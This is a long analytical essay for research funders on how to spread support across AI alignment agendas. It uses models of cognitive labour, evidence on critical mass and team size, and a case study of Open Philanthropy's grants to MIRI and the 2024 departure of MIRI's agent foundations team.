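A funder's hedge adds little if researchers already spread themselves across rival agendas. Kitcher shows how self-interest could lead them to do so. He supposes that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of winning is then the chance that their method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. A chemist using X-rays will switch to building models if their chance of winning would be higher there, even with one more person building models.

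In the example with k at 0.05, if all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has about a 0.3% chance of the prize. The first to switch to building models would have a 0.49% chance, so chemists switch until 85 use X-rays and 15 build models. The chance of a solution is then 0.348. Chemists seeking the prize thus achieve about two thirds of the gain that an ideal planner would, while chemists who all pick the method most likely to be right achieve none.

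Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the priority rule, which gives the first person to make a discovery most or all of the credit, distributes researchers among programmes. He also argues that the rule suits problems where a second success adds little to the first. If he is right, and alignment researchers respond to credit in this way, a funder who supports minority agendas may be paying for a spread of researchers that would exist anyway.

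Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that researchers usually don't know how many people work on each project or how each project's chance of success changes with its staff, as they would need to. To test how much this matters, they simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, although one needed more people to reach it. They placed the scientists on a grid and let each one see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance. A scientist needed a range of about 24 units to see everyone. At 12 units or fewer, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. With so few colleagues in view, each scientist overestimated how much the easier project needed another person.

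Differences of opinion did less harm. When Muldoon and Weisberg let scientists disagree about how hard the projects were but kept their beliefs correct on average, between 1% and 7% chose the wrong project. That rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more. The errors always favoured the easier project when there were 500 scientists, but with only 50, about 17% of the errors favoured the harder one.

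Alignment research is small enough that researchers know roughly who works on what, so not knowing this is probably a smaller problem than in a large science. The assumption that beliefs are correct on average is harder to defend, because alignment researchers have no record of past successes to show them how likely each agenda is to work, and they may share a mistake.

In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens himself describes how the system can break down through herding, where one programme ends up with far more researchers than it should have. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) summarises one of his explanations. Scientists often have no objective way to measure a project's progress in the medium term, so they rely on each other's opinions. Researchers therefore avoid projects their peers dislike, since peers may underrate the results and cut the funding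 before the project produces anything outsiders could measure. Agent foundations seems to face this difficulty.

Credit also depends on who knows whom. In Rubin and Schneider's model in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, two scientists make the same discovery at the same time, and the news spreads through a network of 100 people, each of whom credits whichever discoverer they hear about first. Well-connected scientists get the credit more often. Rubin and Schneider then started a community at the best split between two programmes, 70 people to 30, and let newcomers choose according to where people like themselves had received credit. The community soon moved away from that split. They add that newcomers might also pick a weak programme because it has fewer famous people who could take the credit, which would leave too many researchers in it. Credit can therefore push people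 towards a minority agenda or away from it.

It is doubtful that credit will spread alignment researchers across agendas as the prize does in Kitcher's model. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but nobody can yet confirm that an alignment method works on much more capable systems. Researchers therefore probably earn credit for intermediate results such as papers, tools and benchmark scores, which will attract them to agendas that produce these quickly. Many alignment researchers also cannot freely choose what to work on. Viola points out that free choice describes tenured professors fairly well, but not postdocs and scientists in private companies, whose jobs are often tied to a particular project.

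The small agendas that exist are some evidence on the other side, since a few researchers have spent years on three-person agendas with little prospect of a prize. Kitcher mentions perseverance, personal investment and loyalty as motives that can keep a minority approach going, and these may matter more in alignment than competition for credit. They can keep a founder working, but the founder still needs money to hire a colleague.

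### Limits of the models as a guide to funding

Bedessem (2018), in *The division of cognitive labor*, doubts that models like these can tell funders much, because they are vague about what researchers are dividing. Kitcher writes about methods, while others use the same mathematics for theories, research programmes or whole projects. These can relate to each other in different ways. In an example Bedessem takes from another modeller, one group tries to make new building blocks for DNA and another uses computers to study whether those molecules are stable. Synthetic biology needs both groups, so neither is a hedge against the other's failure.

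If a solution needs both agendas and their chances of success are 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of a solution is 0.03 when they are independent, and it falls to zero if either team closes. Interpretability may partly be a needed second agenda of this kind, since someone may have to check whether the good behaviour that training methods produce is genuine. The argument for funding such an agenda does not depend on the leading one failing. A grantmaker should therefore ask whether an applicant offers a replacement for the leading approach or a part that it lacks.

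Bedessem reports attempts to draw advice for funders from the models. Kummerfeld and Zollman found that scientists left to themselves choose safe projects too often, and concluded that funders should deliberately support some risky ones. Avin simulated several ways of choosing projects and found that a lottery could do best, depending on the size of the field scientists were exploring. Bedessem's criticism applies to both results. Researchers also disagree about which alignment agendas are risky, so it is unclear whether an alignment agenda resembles the "risky" project in such a model.

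Viola also objects that the models let scientists move freely between methods. In practice, a chemist may need a few weeks to change methods, some kinds of research take months of training, and some scientists may never be able to switch. This strengthens the case for funding a rival team continuously, since the leading agenda's staff could not quickly replace it. But it also means that moving an experienced researcher into a minority agenda now wastes part of what that person knows. Viola concludes that it is more efficient to create variety when scientists are training and when institutions hire them.

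He also rejects the idea that scientists' own choices settle the matter. The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate the brain on computers, as one of its two flagship research projects. In 2014, almost 800 European scientists signed an open letter objecting that the choice favoured one approach to neuroscience over others. Viola uses the case to show that a large funder can mostly decide which methods a field pursues.

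Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a research project rests on either sound or faulty assumptions, so its real chance of success is close to one or zero. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, had no chance of explaining chemical reactions however many of them tried. An estimate such as 0.3 therefore reflects what people currently know, and sensible grantmakers can disagree about it.

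A grantmaker can still find out which disagreements matter. If k is 0.05, moving ten of the 100 researchers to the hedge lowers the favoured agenda's chance of success by 0.001, because it was already close to its ceiling. A hedge with a ceiling of 0.1 adds 0.039 if the two agendas never succeed together and 0.028 if they are independent. If its ceiling is 0.02, it still adds about 0.006 in the independent case, several times the loss. If k is 0.01, the same move lowers the favoured agenda's chance by 0.012, and the hedge with a ceiling of 0.1 adds less than 0.010 even if the two never succeed together. In these examples, how close the leading agenda is to its ceiling matters more than a fivefold error in the hedge's ceiling.

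The same test applies to iterative alignment, which has more than 500 people. If k were 0.01, the agenda would have reached 99% of its ceiling, and five more people would add almost nothing. If k were 0.001, it would have reached only 39%, and the next hire might be better placed there than in a small rival. Nobody has measured k, but a grantmaker can ask the leading groups what they would do with five more people. The agenda is probably near its ceiling if they describe more rounds of experiments they are already running, and probably isn't if they describe important work that nobody has time to start. The grantmaker can then ask the small team which of the leading agenda's likely failures would not also undermine its own work.

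## Judging whether an agenda can reach a workable size

A small team can have a good answer to that question and still be a poor hedge, because it may never have enough people to make progress. This is the main argument against giving many agendas a little money each. If every team stays too small, the funder gets almost nothing for its money, and the researchers spend years on work that never gets far enough to test. The same people might achieve more on one or two agendas.

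The curve in the chemists' example left this problem out. It was steepest at the start, so the first person to build models added more than anyone who came later. Kitcher thought this might be unrealistic. In his other version, a method's chance of success rises slowly at first, then faster once a critical mass of people is working on it, and levels off when adding people no longer helps.

### The S-shaped curve

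The formula for this version is:

chance of success = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N²

As before, n is the number of people working on the method, N is the size of the whole community and p is the method's ceiling. But k is now the share of the community that the method needs for full effect, so the method needs kN people to reach it. The formula applies until n reaches kN, and after that the chance stays at p.

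If a method needs 40 people for full effect, the formula gives these results:

| People | Share of the ceiling reached | Average share per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 84% | 2.8% |
| 40 | 100% | 2.5% |

The twentieth person adds about twenty times as much to an agenda's chance of success as the first. Suppose that a funder can pay 40 people and that each of ten agendas has at most a 10% chance of success. If all 40 work on one agenda, its chance of success is 10%. If four work on each, every agenda reaches only 2.8% of its maximum, or a 0.28% chance. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is then at most 2.8%, and only if no two ever succeed together.

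Kitcher distinguishes three ranges of k. They are easier to see if the method's needs stay fixed at 40 people and the size of the community changes. With ceilings of 0.3 for X-rays and 0.1 for model-building, as in the earlier example, the best splits are:

| Chemists | k | On X-rays | On models | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 40 to 60 | the rest | 0.400 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 36 | 24 | 0.356 |
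| 45 | 0.89 | 38 | 7 | 0.306 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 40 | 0 | 0.300 |

If all the chemists used X-rays, the chance would be 0.3 in every row. When k is below ½, the community should staff both methods fully, because it has enough people to do so. When k is between ½ and 1, it can fully staff only one. Splitting the chemists so that both methods are short of people may still be best, but the gain shrinks quickly, and with 45 chemists it is almost nothing. When k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the method with the higher ceiling. At exactly 1, the shares of their ceilings that the two methods reach always add up to 100%, so any split gives a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.1, which is below 0.3.

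Alignment research has between 600 and 1,800 people, by rough counts of staff. If an agenda needs a few dozen, the field as a whole could staff several. But a single funder with money for five people would pay only for the early stage, where adding people yields little progress, unless others join.

### Why one person cannot start a second method

With this curve, competition for credit can fail to produce a second method even when the community could easily staff it. Suppose 200 chemists all use X-rays and want the prize. Each has a 0.15% chance of winning it (0.3 ÷ 200). A chemist who switched to model-building while the others stayed would have a 0.018% chance, about an eighth as large, so nobody switches.

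If ten chemists move together, each has a 0.156% chance, slightly better than before. Nine would not be enough. Others then gain by following the ten, until 150 use X-rays and 50 build models and everyone has the same chance. By then, the community's chance of a solution has risen from 0.3 to 0.4.

Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory heads who can take their students with them when they change methods, which he calls "a certain amount of local autocracy". A funder can do something similar by paying for a whole group at once. If it instead gave separate grants to ten people who each decided alone and in a different year, each of them would face the same odds as the lone chemist.

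### Evidence from British universities

Kitcher borrowed the shape of his curve from population biology and did not test it on data. The best-known attempt to measure critical mass is *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010), by the physicists Kenna and Berche. They used the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the work of university research groups on a scale that ran up to four stars for world-leading research. Kenna and Berche gave each group a quality score using the weights in England's funding formula, which then gave four-star research seven times as much money as two-star research, and three-star research three times as much. A group whose work all had four stars would score 100.

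Kenna and Berche found that larger groups scored higher on average, up to a point. They attribute this to people doing better work when they have colleagues to talk to. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three people, 15 for six and 66 for twelve. If each pair adds something, average quality rises steadily with size. Eventually people have as many colleagues as they can usefully talk to, the group breaks into subgroups, and quality rises more slowly or stops rising. Kenna and Berche call this point the upper critical mass. They located it by fitting two straight lines to each subject's scores and estimating from the data where the lines meet.

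A funder can use the lower critical mass to decide where one more researcher would add most. *Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) gives fitted lines for applied mathematics, in which quality is about 5 + 2.5N for groups of up to 12 people and about 32 + 0.4N for larger ones. A group's total strength is its quality times its size. On these figures, one more person adds 27.5 to the strength of a group of four, 57.5 to a group of ten and about 48 to a group of 20, so the group of ten is the best place for the new post. If quality is flat above the upper critical mass, a new researcher adds more to a smaller group than to a large one only when the smaller group already has more than half the upper critical mass. That halfway point is the lower critical mass, and Kenna and Berche consider groups below it vulnerable to extinction.

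| Subject | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 11 ± 3 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 13 ± 2 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 19 ± 3 |
| Biology | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 21 ± 4 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 25 ± 5 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 41 ± 8 |
| Computer science | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 | 11, 33 or 49 |

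Computer science has three candidate breakpoints that fit about equally well, and Kenna and Berche suspect that the field is several disciplines with different ways of working. They found no breakpoint in pure mathematics, where the smallest group had four people and fitted the same line as the rest.

They advise funders to support medium-sized groups, which fall between the two critical masses. Moving staff from large groups to medium ones would raise a discipline's overall quality. Small groups have to reach the lower critical mass before extra staff do more good there than elsewhere.

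If these numbers carry over to alignment, an agenda that works like pure mathematics could be viable with two or three people, while one that trains and tests models might need six to 25. Agent foundations draws on mathematics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, so it probably needs between two and 10.

These figures are hard to apply to agendas, though. In the assessment, a "group" meant everyone a university submitted in one subject, mostly permanent staff. Six applied mathematicians in one department may work on six unrelated problems. The figures therefore measure how many colleagues a researcher needs nearby, which may not be how many people an agenda needs. An agenda with three people may be better off than its size suggests if they share an office with ten researchers in related areas, and worse off if they work alone in different countries.

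Size may also not be what raises quality, since strong universities may both hire more people and do better research. Kenna and Berche reply that if success mainly caused growth, quality would keep rising with size until it reached the maximum, with no breakpoint. The breakpoint is some evidence for their view, but budgets and student numbers also limit how far a good department can grow. The funding weights matter too, because one-star work counts for nothing and a small group with modest results therefore scores close to zero. Kenna and Berche did find that the heavier weight England gave to four-star work in 2010 hardly changed their estimates.

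Even the critical-mass theory of Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) sets no threshold between hopeless groups and good ones. In *Academic research groups*, they call the change at the critical mass "barely noticeable" and stress that the model describes averages, with some excellent small groups as exceptions. They also report that several analyses of citation counts found no sign of a critical mass in the traditional sense. They cite Mark Harrison, who studied how Soviet officials funded research and fears that Britain's pursuit of critical mass will close small but excellent centres before the government abandons the policy.

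### Studies that count papers and citations

Research on individual teams mostly finds diminishing returns. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) compared the group sizes reported by 398 British biology group leaders with the number of papers each leader had published over five years. Groups twice as large published about 48% more papers. Size made very little difference to how often the papers were cited or to the standing of the journals that published them.

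Cook and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the number of papers about as well as any curve, with roughly ten papers for the leader and two more for each additional member. Larger groups therefore produced fewer papers per person because the leader's contribution was spread over more people, not because each added member contributed less. The researchers conclude that science would gain from funding more leaders with small groups, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. They add that hiring more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders, and that some research needs a large group.

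*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) identifies 19 studies that compared grant size with results. In 17 of them, larger grants brought worse results, no difference, or gains that flattened above some amount. The other two found that larger grants did better, but did not test whether the gains flattened. The amount at which gains flattened varied widely. One study of American medical research put the peak at about $750,000 a year per laboratory, and another found diminishing returns above about $4.5 million for a whole grant.

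Aagaard and colleagues conclude that funding should be less concentrated in most countries and fields. But they say that grants can be too small, and they suspect that the critical mass "may not necessarily be very high". Most of their evidence comes from studies of North American biomedicine that measure success by publications and citations. It also mostly concerns laboratories that already had enough money to run, so it is more useful to funders for judging well-funded groups than for judging a three-person agenda.

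A second review, *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, found more mixed results. It covers 51 papers, 42 of which reach a single overall verdict or none. Of these 42, 15 found that larger units were more productive for their size and nine found the opposite. The advantage of size appeared mostly in whole universities and institutes, where nine papers found it and three found the opposite. For research teams, three papers found an advantage and three found the opposite. This fits the idea that a small team can get many of the benefits of size from the institution around it.

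Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, summarise earlier work as suggesting a minimum team size of around five to eight members, without clear evidence that growth beyond it makes people more productive. In their own data on 57 Danish centres of excellence, citation performance rose with grant size and then seemed to peak. Over a ten-year grant, performance fell in the largest centres and rose in the smaller half.

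These findings weaken the case for large teams, but they do not refute the S-shaped curve, which describes the chance of solving a problem. A paper counts as output even if nobody ever solves the problem. Three people may well publish at a normal rate while lacking the engineers, experiments or variety of skills that a complete solution would need. Nobody has directly measured the chance of a solution for any alignment agenda.

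### Whether small teams are more original

Some people defend small agendas because they think small teams have more original ideas. The main evidence is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an analysis of papers, patents and software. It counted a work as more disruptive if later works cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on, and found that works with more authors were less disruptive. *Small Teams Think Deep*, by one of the same researchers, explains that small teams tended to draw on older, less popular ideas, while large teams followed current ones.

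The finding is now in dispute. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend it in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reporting that it survives corrections for reference-list length, citation impact and period, and that small teams' influence takes a decade or more to show. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), a preprint from October, analyses about 60 million publications and reaches the opposite conclusion. Larger teams cite more references, and longer reference lists automatically lower the score. Once this is corrected for, disruption rises with team size in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The corrected measure also identifies Nobel Prize work and other recognised breakthroughs more reliably than the old one.

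A funder should not base a case for small agendas on this literature until other researchers have checked the preprint. A "team" in these studies also means the people who wrote one paper, so team size can differ from agenda size. A paper with two authors may belong to an agenda with 200 people, and a minority agenda may publish papers with many co-authors.

A study of physicists gives a better reason to value people outside the dominant agenda. In *Don't follow the leader*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) studied more than 250,000 abstracts and identified 303 "superstars", the top 0.1% of authors by a measure of how much others cite their papers. Physicists who worked with superstars or often cited them published more and were cited more, but their work was less innovative, meaning it introduced fewer new combinations of terms. Papers by the people who cited a superstar most were about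 8% more alike than papers by those who cited the same superstar least. This resembles Collins's description of followers who fill in a famous position instead of opening a new one.

However, the superstars scored about ten times higher on innovation than everyone else, partly because they published more. "Independent" physicists in this study are those with few ties to a superstar. Most of them presumably had ordinary university jobs with colleagues and students, so the study is not evidence that isolation makes people original.

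### Alignment agendas with one to three people

In 2022 Adam Gleave, then a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research (now FAR.AI), described a field with few agendas at scale, mainly learning from human feedback and interpretability. There was also a long tail of very different agendas, each pursued by one to three people, mostly independent researchers and graduate students. He thought the tail held many valuable ideas that could grow, but that no institution was helping them grow because the large organisations sensibly concentrated on their own agendas.

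His organisation planned to hire engineers, junior scientists and people skilled at explaining research, and to lend them to outside researchers with their own agendas. It would then invest more in whatever worked. Gleave had helped make this plan, so he had a reason to think the tail was promising. Still, the plan is based on the idea that shared staff could solve the problem of an agenda's small size, and the evidence on universities and institutes would suggest the same.

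The large agendas he named are still large, and small ones still exist. Several entries in Arb Research's 2025 catalogue have five people or fewer. FAR.AI has grown and secured more than $30 million in 2026, but that money went to the whole organisation, so it is weak evidence about small agendas. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to fund many individual researchers, has closed. Nobody has published comparable counts of one- to three-person agendas for 2022 and 2025, so it is unknown whether small agendas are becoming more common.

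If one member of a three-person research group leaves, the number of possible collaborating pairs falls from three to one. The founder is often the only person who can train newcomers, and training them takes time away from research. Few outsiders understand the work well enough to review it, so mistakes can last for years, and grantmakers have to rely on the group's own account of its progress. A junior researcher who leaves after three years may find that no other employer uses the methods they learned.

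*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) gives some evidence that training in a large group helps. Among researchers who stayed in academia, those who had trained in big groups were more likely to become top-cited scientists. But big groups may attract stronger students, and researchers who do less well may often leave academia.

Still, a tiny agenda can be worth its cost even if it is unlikely to succeed at its present size, because its members could train others if the leading approach failed. On the S-shaped curve, their direct contribution is close to zero, and nearly all their value is in shortening the time the agenda would take to grow. A funder should decide whether it is paying to keep knowledge alive or to produce a working method. Keeping knowledge alive may take only two or three people, provided they write down what they know and can teach it.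 An agenda that has to produce a working method on its own probably needs at least five to ten people, and perhaps many more if it depends on experiments.

### Three numbers to ask for

A grantmaker can roughly judge whether an agenda will reach a workable size from how many senior researchers it has, how many people join it each year, and how many outsiders read its work.

Senior researchers are those who could lead the agenda if the founder left. If there is only one, the agenda depends on that person staying able and willing to continue. In the British biology data, a leader accounted for about as many papers as five other members, so a second leader may add more than several assistants. A funder can check how many leaders an agenda has by asking each supposed leader separately what they would work on next and why. If the others only repeat the founder's plan, the agenda has one leader.

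Over time, an agenda's size settles at the number of people who join each year multiplied by the number of years they stay. If one person joins each year and stays three years, the group settles at three people. If four join each year and stay five years, it settles at 20. Training limits how many people can join each year. If a senior researcher can train two newcomers at a time and training takes two years, each senior researcher can bring in only one person a year, so a founder working alone cannot build a group of 20 until some of the recruits begin to train others. Grantmakers should ask for the names of everyone who joined or left in the past three years, since a team can stay at three people because nobody applies, it has no money to hire, or people keep leaving.

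Outside readers are people who have used, checked or seriously criticised an agenda's work and are not paid by its team. A fair review probably needs at least two or three. A grantmaker can ask the team to name them, then ask each reader for the agenda's main claim and the best objection to it. Readers who can give neither should not count.

The grantmaker also needs to estimate the size the agenda is aiming for, and can do so by asking what the team would do with 5, 10 and 20 people. If each new person could start a separate piece of work at once, the curve that rises fastest at the start is probably the right one, and a small grant is useful. If the important work cannot begin until the team has, say, two engineers, an experimentalist and a theorist, the S-shaped curve is a better guide. AI research agents may lower these numbers, so the estimate needs to be recent.

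The grantmaker can then compare the grant with the target size. Assuming an invented but plausible cost of £110,000 a year per researcher, £1 million pays for three people for three years or ten people for about eleven months. If an agenda has three researchers and needs ten to make progress, the grantmaker should find out who will pay for the other seven before offering to fund the three, or else say openly that the grant is meant to preserve the agenda's knowledge.

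## Telling a neglected agenda from a failing one

A grantmaker can see from these numbers how small an agenda is, but not why. Perhaps nobody has looked at it closely, or perhaps a dozen capable people have looked, decided it would not work, and moved on without writing down their reasons.

A neglected agenda and a failing one look the same from outside. Each has few staff, few citations, several failed grant applications and a founder who says that critics have not understood it. Recruitment numbers don't distinguish students who never heard of the agenda from those who gave it up after a month. Field surveys don't settle the matter either. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety says that its catalogue mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write papers, and that a missing name is not strong evidence against a researcher. The people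 involved may also be biased, since a struggling team would prefer to think its agenda is neglected, and its rivals may call the agenda refuted after reading only a summary.

### Evidence that separates the two cases

The best evidence that an agenda is neglected rather than failing is a correct prediction that the team published before anyone knew the result and that most other researchers thought unlikely. Alignment teams that work with current models can make such predictions, for example that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive. Teams in agent foundations seldom can, so a grantmaker has to look at their progress on the problems they set themselves. A team that listed five problems three years ago should be able to say which it has solved, which it has dropped, and why. Swapping a hard problem for an easier one every year is a bad sign, although discovering that the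 original question was confused can be real progress.

Use by outsiders is better evidence of an agenda's value than praise. Someone with no tie to the team who builds on its theorem has probably spent months on it, whereas a citation in an introduction takes a minute. Grantmakers can also ask former members why they left. A departure is weak evidence about the idea if the salary had run out. It is much stronger evidence if the person gave up a secure post because they had stopped believing in the agenda, though the grantmaker should ask whether they doubted the idea itself or only that it would be ready in time.

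The philosopher Imre Lakatos based a test on the first two kinds of evidence in a 1970 essay on scientific research programmes. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a belt of further assumptions that they adjust when observations go against them. Lakatos did not count contrary evidence as failure, since every programme faces it. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of these turn out to be right. It is degenerating if they only explain away facts that other people found first. Newton's programme was progressive. Edmond Halley, for example, used it to correctly predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758.

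The test's known weakness is that it sets no deadline. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and one of his examples was the programme of William Prout, an English chemist who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute Prout for the rest of the century, but scientists later found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37. Lakatos therefore thought that a scientist could reasonably stay with a losing programme. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit has no practical force, because a scientist can always wait a little longer. Lakatos was stricter with funders, and wrote in 1971 that research foundations should refuse money to people who persist with a degenerating programme. He also asked for leniency towards young programmes,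 which can need decades to produce their first confirmed prediction, but he never said when a programme stops being young.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

A funder can try these tests on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because both MIRI and its main funder published their reasoning. MIRI is an American nonprofit that turned to full-time technical research in 2013, with agent foundations as its main agenda. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

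Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge because MIRI stood outside academia and few people had the background to assess it. So it asked MIRI for five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI thought noteworthy, preferably from newer staff, since it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisers assigned to each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

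The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper about a proof-checking system that reasons about itself, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. At its 2015 rate, MIRI had spent about $2.5 million in 18 months, although the five results were only part of its work. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

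Open Philanthropy declined the larger grant and gave $500,000 in August 2016, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016), a record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that provided the money. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the grant. Its verdict might be wrong, and if so, the money could do a great deal of good, especially since traditional funders were likely to give less to MIRI's research than to most other work that Open Philanthropy could support. Of its advisers, Christiano had thought about these problems longest and was the most optimistic. MIRI expected standard approaches to fail, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to study how they could. It also wanted to reward MIRI for having described the alignment problem early, and to compensate its staff for the time they spent on the review. Open Philanthropy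 said it could have defended any sum from zero to $1.5 million a year.

MIRI had made a prediction of its own. Before the review, it wrote that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made progress. This sounds like an excuse prepared in advance, but it has a consequence that a grantmaker can calculate. Suppose the grantmaker gives an agenda a 20% chance of being sound. Suppose also that a typical reviewer would be unimpressed 90% of the time if it is sound, because it is so hard to follow, and 98% of the time if it isn't. These figures are invented. After one unimpressed review, the chance that the agenda is sound falls from 20% to 19%:

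0.2 × 0.90 / (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.19

After one enthusiastic review, it rises to 56%:

0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.56

If MIRI was right about its reviewers, their verdict was weak evidence, but an enthusiastic reader would be strong evidence. The enthusiasm is weaker evidence if the grantmaker had to ask many people to find it. With one enthusiast among thirteen independent reviewers, the chance is 31%.

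The next year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Logical induction had been the fifth result in 2016 and the only one that no outside reviewer saw, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. It remained sceptical on balance, but thought there was now a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, since it had made other grants in the area.

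| Award date | Amount | Period | Stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Some value, but strong reservations about the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive review, and less worry about the signal |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Combined judgements of a committee |

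These grants total $14.6 million. The 2019 figure, from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), includes money added that November. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists $6.2 million of the last grant, and MIRI (2020) attributes the remaining $1.46 million to Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Together with an earlier award, that grant covered about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. But Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, so the larger sums do not mean that it thought better of the research.

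### What MIRI concluded about its own work

Ten months after the largest award, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its leading project had "largely failed". That project, begun in 2017 and kept mostly private, was a search for a new basis for building AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method by which developers train today's models. It was separate from MIRI's work on agent foundations. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main effort, partly because progress was slow and he thought the field was working to a deadline. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

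The funder had therefore raised its support because of a result in agent foundations just as MIRI was making something else its main work. Outsiders couldn't read the new work, so they couldn't check whether it had made successful predictions or whether anyone used its results. The agent foundations researchers continued their work and did publish. Scott Garrabrant developed a new mathematical description of agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true. MIRI thought Kosoy and Appel's theory was promising because it seemed to apply to several problems at once. Such breadth is a sign of progress by Lakatos's standard, but MIRI was judging its own researchers' work.

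MIRI next changed the priorities of the whole organisation. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo (2024), wrote that policy and communications would probably come before research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time without one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians had proved more willing to listen. One staff member dissented in the same post, arguing that research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium to long term.

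In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI considered keeping the team under its legal umbrella with separate funding but decided against it. A shortage of money does not obviously explain the decision, since MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) reported just over two years of reserves. In a discussion of MIRI's June newsletter, a staff member explained that the leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad that it existed.

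### Agent foundations since the team left

The researchers did not find a new institution. A network set up to apply for money on their behalf won only small grants, and they went back to applying individually. That August, Abram Demski, one of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had opened a page for public donations. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision that ended his post and on looking for another. Dovetail, another small group in the area, averaged about two full-time people that year, by its leader's estimate in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

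Whether agent foundations has survived depends on which version of the field is meant. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference in March for about 35 people, the third in a series. Its topics included logical induction, causality, learning theory and decision theory, a wider range than MIRI's old agenda. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion that includes mattmacdermott, had already defined the field more broadly than "old-school MIRI-type" work. Some neighbouring groups have also started up, such as AIXI Labs, which Dellago describes as working on the theory of an idealised learning agent.

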